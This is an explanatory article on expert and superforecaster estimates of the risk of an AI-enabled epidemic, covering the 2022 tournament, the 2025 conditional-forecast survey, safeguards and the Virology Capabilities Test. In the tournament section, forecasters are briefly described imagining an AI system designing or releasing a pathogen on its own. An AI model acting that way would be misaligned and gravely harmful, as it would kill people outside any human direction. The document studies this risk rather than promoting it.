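# Expert and superforecaster estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe

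## What the forecasters were asked to estimate

An AI-enabled biological catastrophe is a mass-casualty epidemic that people start, on purpose or by accident, with help from artificial intelligence. None is on record, but since 2022 researchers have tried to estimate the probability of one by collecting numerical forecasts from specialists in biology and biosecurity (the field that tries to prevent the misuse or escape of dangerous organisms) and from people who have forecast well on other subjects.

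Much of the interest comes from tests that several AI companies run to check whether their large language models (LLMs) could help someone with dangerous biological work. LLMs, such as ChatGPT or Claude, are systems trained on text that answer questions and follow instructions. The test scores do not measure how much more likely an epidemic has become. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives the example of a study in which AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and asks how that would change the chance of a major outbreak.

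The answer depends partly on how much a person can learn from text. Work in a wet lab, where people handle cells, chemicals and organisms, draws on tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes with practice and is hard to write down. Parry, Williams and colleagues note in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that experts disagree sharply about how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back. "Uplift" is how much better people perform with AI than with just the internet and other existing tools, so an LLM that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides none.

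### The event

Two of the main studies cover nearly the same event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked for its probability in 2028. Parry and colleagues, who later used a close variant, count both deliberate and accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as human-caused. Epidemics in which AI played no part also count, so the headline probability covers more than AI-enabled catastrophes. The effect of AI appears only in how much that probability changes when forecasters assume a more capable AI system.

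Small differences in wording change which events count. Parry and colleagues also counted events that caused $1 trillion in damage. An outbreak that killed 20,000 people and shut down trade for months might qualify on damage alone, so a consistent forecaster must rate this event at least as likely as one defined only by deaths. Righetti set a lower threshold of 10,000 excess deaths within three years, but limited the culprits much more strictly, to one person or a group of at most five acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. This definition excludes all accidents, as well as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s, because more than five of its members worked on them.

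At the other extreme, one question in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), was about an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. That is about 80 million people, 800 times the threshold of 100,000. Other XPT questions were about biological weapons, with thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the experts expected more attacks than the superforecasters did at the 1,000-death threshold, but fewer at the 100,000-death threshold.

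Accidents are also hard to count, because investigators may never agree on where an outbreak began. Williams, who wrote that account with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, says that for the question on laboratory escapes, a panel of experts would judge how likely each outbreak was to have come from a laboratory. An outbreak with a 30% chance of a laboratory origin would count as 0.3 of an event.

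The estimates also depend heavily on the length of the period. The superforecasters in the tournament put the probability of the 1% event at 0.25% by 2030 and 4% by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts such figures into average yearly risks of about 0.04% up to 2030, 0.06% from then to 2050 and 0.05% in the second half of the century. The estimate for 2100 is sixteen times the estimate for 2030, mostly because it covers a period roughly ten times as long, and partly because the yearly risk is higher after 2030.

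### Forecasting without a record

Forecasters had no past cases of a deliberate epidemic with 100,000 deaths to count. According to an old story, the Black Death entered Europe through a plague attack at the siege of Caffa in 1346, but the historical work that Williams cites gives the siege little importance. Most forecasters in the tournament counted only attacks that would have met the definition, so they arrived at a past frequency of zero for nearly every question about biological weapons. The exception was an attack by a state with at least 1,000 deaths, for which they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. The record of accidents is less clear, and forecasters disagreed about whether to count only confirmed laboratory escapes or also suspected ones and near misses.

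The absence of any deliberate epidemic since 1945 is weak evidence of how small the risk is. If the true chance had been 0.3% in every year, there would still be about a 79% chance of seeing none in eighty years. If it had been 0.03%, that chance would be about 98%. Because the record is consistent with both rates, forecasters have to use judgement to choose between them.

Policymakers faced the same shortage of cases long before LLMs, and some of them polled experts. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is a much-cited example. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in weapons and national security "whose opinions I value and respect", and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years. The median answer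 was 10% and the average 19.7%. Lugar did not define "numerous", so respondents may have had death tolls as different as fifty and fifty thousand in mind.

The most widely repeated figure was a chance "as high as 50%" of some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. The experts were not asked for it. Lugar produced it himself by combining their answers on the four kinds of attack, after warning that a simple formula would not work because the four risks are not independent. He did not explain his method, and Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reconstruct it. Compounding the four medians (10%, 10%, 15% and 25%) as though the risks were independent gives 48%, which may be where the figure came from. CBS News reported the 50% as the experts' own conclusion, and twenty years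 later Righetti's review of earlier polls still attributes it to them.

In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, remarked that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to hold up. Booker and colleagues, writing nearly two decades after the survey, found that none of the attacks in its questions had happened, and they rate its predictive record as poor. That rating seems fair for the combined figure, since a 50% chance in each five-year period would produce four periods in a row without an attack only about 6% of the time. The rating is harsh on the median biological estimate, because at 10% per period the chance of twenty years without a major biological attack is about two in three.

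Booker and colleagues also noticed an odd cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of responses fell in that band, compared with 4.5% in the band just below and 3.7% in the band just above. Many respondents had probably written exactly 50%. Some of them may have meant "I don't know", but their answers are averaged in as estimates of a 50% chance.

### Experts and superforecasters

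The organisers of these studies chose experts for their knowledge of the subject, but selected them differently each time. The tournament had 14 experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students. Its organisers recruited partly through groups that work on threats to human survival, and Williams suspects that these experts worried more about catastrophe than the field as a whole does. The experts in the 2025 survey included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of those 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, and most held a doctorate.

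Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. Those in the tournament had either received the label in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues or done very well in later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The questions in such contests are usually geopolitical and resolve soon enough for the forecasts to be scored.

A virologist knows how often experiments fail for reasons that no published paper mentions, and a biosecurity researcher may know what past attackers tried and where they gave up. A superforecaster usually has no first-hand knowledge of either, but has repeatedly learned that a forecast of 5% should have been 1%. Williams says it is unsettled whether the skill gained this way carries over from short-run questions to rare events decades away. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the 2025 survey, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what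 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events from anyone.

Experts may also have reasons to give high estimates. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in the appendix to their analysis of the Lugar survey, quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Bialik gave no data for this. Some evidence suggests that experts' background affects their estimates, though not always upwards. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes a later poll of bioweapons specialists in which those with training in biology often thought an attack less likely than the other participants did, and those over 50 thought it more likely than their younger colleagues did. The make-up of a panel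 can therefore shift its median estimate even when the question doesn't involve AI.

### Baseline and conditional estimates

A baseline estimate is the probability that a forecaster gives without assuming any particular AI capability. It already allows for whatever AI progress the forecaster thinks likely, so it is not an estimate for a world without AI. A conditional estimate is the probability that the same forecaster gives assuming a stated event has happened, such as an LLM matching a team of expert virologists on a test. The forecaster may infer from that event that AI has advanced in other ways too, so the difference between the two estimates can reflect more than the effect of that one skill.

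A forecaster's baseline estimate is an average of their estimates for futures in which the condition holds and those in which it fails, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster with a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional estimate of 1.5% therefore cannot think the condition more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the condition then turns out to hold, the 0.3% is out of date. Group medians follow this rule only loosely, because the median answers to the two questions can come from different people.

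### Years and averages

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% are the median expert's baseline and one of the conditional estimates in the 2025 survey. Both are risks for one year. If the yearly risk p stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 3% for a yearly risk of 0.3% and about 14% for 1.5%. Over a century, the risks would be about 26% and 78%. However, few people expect a risk that depends on AI to stay constant, and the forecasters gave figures only for 2028.

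Researchers must also reduce many answers to one. If five forecasters give 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median, or middle answer, is 0.3%, while the mean is about 2.3%. The 10% answer accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that mean. If that forecaster had said 30% instead, the mean would rise to 6.3% and the median would stay at 0.3%.

The studies mostly report medians for this reason, but a median doesn't reflect how high the highest forecasts are. The median of the five invented forecasts would still be 0.3% if the most worried forecaster had said 2%, but the mean would change. Anyone who calculates expected deaths by giving all five forecasters equal weight needs the mean. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, shows some of the variation that the median leaves out. For the five invented forecasts, it runs from 0.1% to 1%. Real answers can spread wider.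 In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the range ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of two hundred.

The table lists the main studies by date. The months for the 2025 survey come from a news report that Wish Pittsburgh carried.

| Study | Date of forecasts | Participants | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament (Williams) | June to October 2022 | 89 superforecasters; 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, by 2030, 2050 or 2100; separate questions on weapons and laboratory escapes |
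| Survey on LLM capabilities (Williams and colleagues) | December 2024 to February 2025 | 46 experts; 22 superforecasters | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 |
| Stage-by-stage estimate (Righetti) | 2025 | The author; six experts and five superforecasters as reviewers | Attack by one to five people causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, per year |
| Forecasts of a laboratory trial (Parry and colleagues) | After August 2025, repeated three months later | 30 superforecasters; 30 biosecurity experts; 17 virologists | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028; also the result of the trial |

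## The 2022 tournament and the gap between experts and superforecasters

The earliest forecasts in the table come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The 169 participants estimated risks from disease, AI, nuclear war and climate change. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had collected experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction, but that nobody had asked superforecasters. The experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100.

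### Stages and rewards

Participants first made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts together. In the third stage, they merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants gave written reasons throughout, which came to more than five million words.

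The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For short-run questions, they set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected payment if they report what they really believe.

A bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the tournament used a different reward for the long-run questions. It paid participants for accurately predicting the answers of the superforecasters and the other experts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In a separate experiment, Karger and colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One was paid for predicting superforecasters' answers, another was paid for predicting the outcome, and the third had no incentive. The first two were about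 equally accurate, and both did better than the third. However, the tournament's main figures are participants' own beliefs on the long-run questions, for which they were not paid.

The organisers kept the most serious biological questions out of the debates because written arguments about how a pathogen might kill a large part of humanity could help someone who wanted to create one. They asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, and did not ask for reasons. Participants did debate a less extreme question about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity.

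### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

In the two surveys, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or about 800 million people today. Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities for 2100 from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The figures for the 1% threshold are from the last stage of the tournament, and the others are from the survey after it.

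| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% |
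| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

"Natural" here means only that nobody has genetically engineered the pathogen. An unmodified virus that escaped from a laboratory would presumably count as natural, so the figures for engineered pathogens do not cover every human-caused epidemic.

For engineered pathogens, the gap grows with the death toll. The experts' median is about two and a half times the superforecasters' at the 1% threshold, nearly four times at 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. If each group's medians are treated as one person's forecasts, the superforecasters gave a catastrophe about a one-in-eighty chance of ending in extinction, and the experts gave it a one-in-three chance. Most of the gap on extinction therefore comes from disagreement about how many people would survive a catastrophe, rather than whether one would happen.

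Experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at about 0.004%. Karger concluded that the experts were not simply exaggerating every small risk. Both groups could consult a long record of epidemics and asteroid impacts, but had none for engineered pathogens. Despite the record of epidemics, the experts' estimate of the risk of a natural pathogen killing over 1% of humanity was more than twice the superforecasters' estimate.

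Both groups gave lower estimates than the best-known earlier one. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from pathogens at about 3.3% by 2120. The experts' combined figure for extinction was 1.01%, and the superforecasters' was 0.012%. Some of the difference is to be expected, because Ord's estimate also covers disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

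### Forecasts of biological attacks

The organisers also asked how many biological attacks would exceed certain death tolls by 2050. The experts expected 3.4 attacks with more than 1,000 deaths, two by non-state actors (individuals or groups without official ties to a government) and 1.4 by states. The superforecasters expected two, one by each type of attacker. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the superforecasters gave the higher estimates, with medians of 0.038 for non-state actors and 0.15 for states, while the experts' median was zero for both.

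The superforecasters' two figures add up to about 0.19 attacks in 28 years, or roughly 0.7% a year. That is the same order of magnitude as the 0.3% that the median expert later gave for 2028, although the later question also counts accidents. States account for four-fifths of the superforecasters' total, but Righetti's estimate excludes them because it covers only lone attackers and groups of up to five.

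The experts' forecast of zero attacks by 2050 is hard to reconcile with the 10.25% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The later end date explains part of the difference. Laboratory accidents probably do not explain the rest, because the experts expected only 0.5 laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, fewer than the superforecasters' 0.68. Some experts may also have given the most likely number of attacks, zero, when they should have given an average, which would be 0.05 for someone who sees a 5% chance of one attack.

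Williams suggests two other explanations. Participants may not have checked their overall estimates against their estimates for each route to disaster. Or the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on its own, which might not count as an attack by a state or a non-state actor.

### Who answered

Fourteen biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament, and seven answered the one after it. The number of superforecasters responding fell only from 89 to 73. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so the experts' figures of 3% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction are each in effect one person's answer. With so few respondents, they are poor evidence of what biosecurity specialists in general believed.

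The experts were also an unusual selection. The organisers recruited some of them through an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long prioritised threats to human survival. About 42% of the experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Three superforecasters declined Karger's invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not real, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also wondered whether the most alarmed experts had stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than spend fifty hours forecasting them, but he became less concerned about this because the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys.

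### Arguments for high and low numbers

Each team wrote a document with the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for plausible higher and lower forecasts. The later teams included both experts and superforecasters, so the documents give the reasons for high and low forecasts but do not always show which group an argument came from.

For natural pathogens, most teams started from the historical frequency of epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. They usually estimated it at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of such an epidemic by 2100. Both groups' medians were well below that, mainly because participants expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep improving. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in a connected world only a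 wholly new pathogen could now do the same. Participants with higher forecasts pointed to faster travel, ageing populations, and changes in climate and land use that bring people into contact with new diseases.

The arguments for a high estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens were mainly about technology. Most teams expected making or altering pathogens to become easier, so more people would be able to make a dangerous one. Several participants thought this would help attackers more than defenders. Others doubted that anyone could easily produce a virus that was both deadly and contagious enough, or that an attacker who had one would use it successfully.

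Participants with low forecasts argued mainly from motive. They said biological weapons are costly and difficult to develop, nobody can aim them reliably, and they have no record of success. One participant could not see why a state would choose them "with so many other ways to kill people". This argument is strongest for governments that want to defeat a particular enemy, weaker for groups that want to kill indiscriminately, and does not apply to accidents. Participants with higher forecasts replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological one as a deterrent, and that new technology might remove some of the old drawbacks.

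AI played a small part in these arguments. Under engineered pathogens, participants mostly discussed tools for making and modifying organisms. AI came up more under the separate questions about AI-caused catastrophes, where many participants mentioned an AI system designing or releasing a pathogen. Sceptics answered that creating a new pathogen would take a great deal of laboratory work, however intelligent its designer, and that AI might also speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was yet asking whether a chatbot could guide a beginner through laboratory work.

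### Whether debate narrowed the gap

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The clearest movement was on AI, where the experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

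The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly, so the gap between the groups widened. The same pattern appears among the people who answered both surveys, so dropouts do not explain it. It is unclear whether debate explains it, since participants never debated this question.

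Karger, who read the discussion as it happened, told 80,000 Hours that some exchanges were excellent and others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing". In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's estimate as a reason for a high forecast, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Karger now thinks the tournament had too many questions and too little structure for participants to work out why they disagreed.

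More time might not have narrowed the gap. In a later project on AI risk, the institute brought together 22 people, some worried and some sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They came to understand one another's arguments but barely changed their estimates. One reason may be that people's estimates reflect general views about how fragile the world is, which an argument about laboratory methods would not change. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for pathogens also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and AI.

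Part of the gap may also come from the difficulty of estimating the probability of rare events. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public about human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. After the same people saw a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, their median fell to one in 15 million. Some of them seem to have picked the lowest probability on the list, so the second answer is not necessarily better. Karger had not tried this with experts or superforecasters, but if their answers are even a fraction as changeable, a difference between 1% and 0.01% may partly reflect how they handle small probabilities.

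The questions resolved so far do not show which group to trust on the larger risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on 38 short-run questions, and accuracy was unrelated to how worried participants were about catastrophe. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Any allowance they made for AI in their biological forecasts was therefore probably also too small.

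### Whether the gap persists

A newer study by the institute allows another comparison of the two groups, though not on biology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make regular forecasts about AI. They are AI experts, not biologists. The 277 who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists, economists, people working in industry and researchers at policy think tanks.

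In May and June 2026 the panel forecast major harms of every kind from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among the experts and, this time, slightly higher among the superforecasters, at 70%. Participants thought mostly of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate human use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

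This does not show that the gap has closed for catastrophic events. An event with 50 deaths is millions of times smaller than one that kills a tenth of humanity, and the tournament's two groups had been closer on engineered pathogens at the lower death tolls. The panel used the tournament's 10% threshold to define AI-related catastrophe, but the institute's summary gives only the experts' figures for that risk. Their median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and AI is no more than a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

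Those figures suggest that the choice of experts matters a great deal. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12% by 2100, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. The 2026 panel's estimate assuming slow progress matches the superforecasters' 2022 figure, and even its estimate assuming rapid progress is below that of the 2022 experts. The questions differ, since the 2022 forecasts did not assume a particular rate of progress, but the change in panel members probably explains part of the gap between the two groups of experts. The same may be true of biology, where the institute's 2025 survey recruited a larger and more specialised group of experts and found that their estimates were much closer to the superforecasters'.

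## The 2025 survey: how AI that matches virologists changed the estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute published its next study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in July 2025. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Each participant gave a baseline estimate and then estimates conditional on LLMs having particular skills. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if an LLM matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which one had already done by the time the study came out.

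### Who took part

For the 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute drew more heavily on working scientists than it had in 2022. Besides laboratory faculty, think-tank researchers and workshop participants, it recruited members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a network of researchers who design and build biological systems. It reported that 46% of the experts had studied a branch of biology, 26% had studied medicine, and 78% had a doctorate. Thirty-eight experts reported expertise in biosecurity and 35 in wet-lab biology, including 27 who reported both.

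This panel is much better than the tournament's fourteen biorisk experts, but it is still not a random sample of either field. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity usually already think the subject is important, and they may worry about it more than most biologists do. Faculty at molecular biology laboratories have less reason to share that concern. The institute's summary does not give separate medians for the two groups, so it is hard to tell how much the mix of participants affected the result.

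The larger panel also makes the median steadier. The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each expert median, which indicates how far the median might move if the institute repeated the survey with a similar group. By one common method, the interval for 46 people runs from about the 16th lowest answer to the 31st. For the 22 superforecasters, it would run from about the 6th to the 17th, a larger share of the group. These intervals don't measure disagreement, because adding more people would narrow them even if the participants disagreed just as much.

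Participants' individual risk estimates were probably very far apart. Participants also estimated how often people with different training could make a virus, and Righetti, a co-author of the survey, found that these answers spanned several orders of magnitude in both groups. Forecasts for 2028 also varied widely in the later survey by Parry and colleagues.

### Thirteen scenarios

Each of the thirteen scenarios supposed that an LLM had achieved a certain result in an evaluation during the first quarter of 2026. In one, the LLM matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. In another, it gave strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats. Participants also considered what would happen if AI enabled many non-experts to make live influenza virus, a result that only a trial with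 people in a laboratory could establish.

Tying the forecasts to test results is useful because people can agree more easily on whether an AI system beat a given score than on whether it "understands virology". If experts say in advance how much a result would worry them, a company or government that later sees that result can interpret it using estimates that nobody adjusted after the fact. However, forecasters have to guess how well test results carry over to the real world, and they may all guess differently.

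The table gives the median expert's answers for four cases. The third column converts each yearly risk into the average interval between such epidemics if the risk stayed at that level.

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 333 years |
| An LLM matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
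| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

Several other capabilities also raised the median to about 1.5%, so the result does not depend on the details of the VCT. The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts', unlike in 2022. The lower death toll may explain some of this change. However, with only 22 superforecasters, a modest difference between the groups could easily have gone undetected.

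### What the fivefold increase measures

Because the 1.5% estimate is conditional, part of the rise from 0.3% may reflect what forecasters inferred about AI progress in general. An LLM that passed the test in early 2026 would probably have stronger successors by 2028.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI progress is fast and a 95% chance that it is slow. The risk of an epidemic in 2028 is 2% if progress is fast and 0.2% if it is slow. An LLM has an 80% chance of passing the test by early 2026 in the fast case, and a 2% chance in the slow one. The forecaster's baseline is then

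0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.29%.

The probability of a pass is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059, and 0.04 of that comes from the fast case. A pass therefore raises the probability of fast progress from 5% to about 68%, and the estimate becomes

0.68 × 2% + 0.32 × 0.2% ≈ 1.4%.

These invented numbers come close to the survey's medians, even though passing the test does not itself raise the risk in the example. The whole increase comes from what passing indicates about AI progress. Real forecasters presumably thought that skill at troubleshooting would also help an attacker directly, but the two medians alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

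In the same example, the forecaster's estimate drops from the 0.3% baseline to 0.22% if no LLM passes the test. The estimate if an LLM does pass is therefore more than six times the estimate if none does, compared with about five times the baseline.

### When half of non-experts can make a virus

The influenza scenario sounds more alarming than the VCT scenario because it assumes that people have succeeded at the work in a laboratory. Righetti calculates from the survey's answers that only about 1% of science graduates could make such a virus now. Raising the success rate of non-experts to 50% would therefore be a very large change, but the median expert put the risk in that scenario at only 1.25%, about four times the baseline.

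One explanation is that experts thought other obstacles would remain, since someone who can make a virus must still want to cause an epidemic, and the virus must spread. Another is that an LLM able to match a team of virologists might help with much more than influenza, and might also help people who already have laboratory training. The difference between 1.25% and 1.5% is also small enough to be due to chance.

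The later survey gives some support to the 1.25% figure. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that half the novices in a laboratory trial had completed its three core tasks, which are steps towards making a virus. The median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was then 1.3%. The two questions differ because completing those tasks falls short of making influenza, and the later definition of an outbreak also included economic damage. Still, forecasters in both surveys thought that a very large gain in novices' skill would increase the risk only about fourfold.

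Righetti modelled only attacks by up to five people and estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths rises from 0.15% to 1.3% if AI helps with laboratory work, planning and the discovery of dangerous viruses. Righetti found this roughly in line with the survey, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the survey's answers helped determine the model's inputs.

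### How many people would die

The survey's threshold was 100,000 deaths, but an epidemic like COVID-19 kills many millions, so the participants also estimated how deadly a human-caused epidemic would be. Righetti treats their answers as a check on the historical record rather than as separate evidence, because the participants saw information about past epidemics before answering.

But forecasters, and the experts in particular, thought an epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was much less likely than the long-run history of natural epidemics implies. Righetti suggests they may have thought such a virus would be much harder to create on purpose. If so, the survey's experts were less worried about the worst outcomes than those in the 2022 tournament.

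Multiplying the annual probability by the 100,000-death threshold gives a minimum expected toll of 300 deaths a year at 0.3% and 1,500 at 1.5%. Righetti assumes that an epidemic that takes off kills 2.5 million people on average, which would raise the expected toll to 7,500 deaths a year at the baseline and 37,500 in the VCT scenario. Both calculations use the median forecast, not the mean.

### How much safeguards would help

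Participants next considered whether policy could undo the increase. They assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, then revised their forecasts as if two kinds of protection were also in place.

The first applied to AI companies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer has trained it to refuse. Protection against jailbreaks is much less useful if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because they can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing.

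The second applied to companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. Major economies would require them by law to check who their customers are and to screen orders for anything suspicious.

With both safeguards in place, the median expert's estimate in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. This removed about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline. The estimate in the 10% scenario also fell close to the baseline. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues call this the more encouraging part of their findings.

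The remaining 0.1 points may understate what AI would still add. Screening DNA orders would also stop some people who had never used AI, so the risk with the safeguards but no advance in AI might be below 0.3%. If experts put that risk at 0.2%, for example, AI would still double it to 0.4%. The forecasts also depend on how well each participant expected the measures to work. The description would have fit a screening law that every supplier obeyed or one that a few ignored.

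The survey also asked what share of science graduates could acquire the DNA for a dangerous influenza strain. According to Righetti, the median expert thought only 10% could, even without mandatory screening. A large cluster of experts gave much higher figures, and some of them cited private tests of the screening system. A screening law would mainly stop that 10% if the median is right, but it would block a step that most novices could otherwise complete if the cluster is right.

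Righetti gives more weight to the cluster. The question was about science graduates in general, but the ones who matter are those who could also do the laboratory work. They are likely to be more capable and persistent than average, so more than 10% of them would probably succeed.

### Which safeguards are in place

The 0.4% estimate does not describe the situation in late 2026, because the full package is not in force. Some companies keep their models' weights closed, but Chinese developers publish the weights of models only some months behind the best proprietary ones. Protection against jailbreaks is further along. In 2025 Anthropic introduced classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Righetti lists these among the measures already available, along with filtering dangerous material out of training data and limiting who can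 use a model. Methods for protecting open models were only beginning to appear.

Screening of DNA orders was still mostly voluntary when Righetti wrote in 2025. Governments in some major economies had issued nonbinding guidelines, and companies' practices varied widely. The survey's scenario assumed a much higher standard, with screening legally required in all the major economies.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

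The scenario that produced the 1.5% figure depended on the VCT, a test of practical knowledge of virology. A team led by Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the test. A typical question describes an experiment with a bad or puzzling result, sometimes shown in an image, and the person or AI system taking the test has to work out what went wrong.

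Troubleshooting is worth testing because written instructions rarely work perfectly the first time. Righetti notes that researchers often have to adapt a published method to their own laboratory by trial and error, and that non-experts find this especially hard. An experienced virologist has seen many of the failures before. If an LLM can give the same diagnosis a virologist would, a beginner might need less time with a mentor. The test does not measure whether the beginner could describe the problem accurately or carry out the advice competently.

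OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, did better on the VCT than 94% of expert virologists, according to *AI and biological risk*, an online analysis of when AI might reach dangerous levels of biological skill. Both the model and the virologists answered multiple-choice questions, whereas someone in a laboratory must think of the possible causes without a list to choose from.

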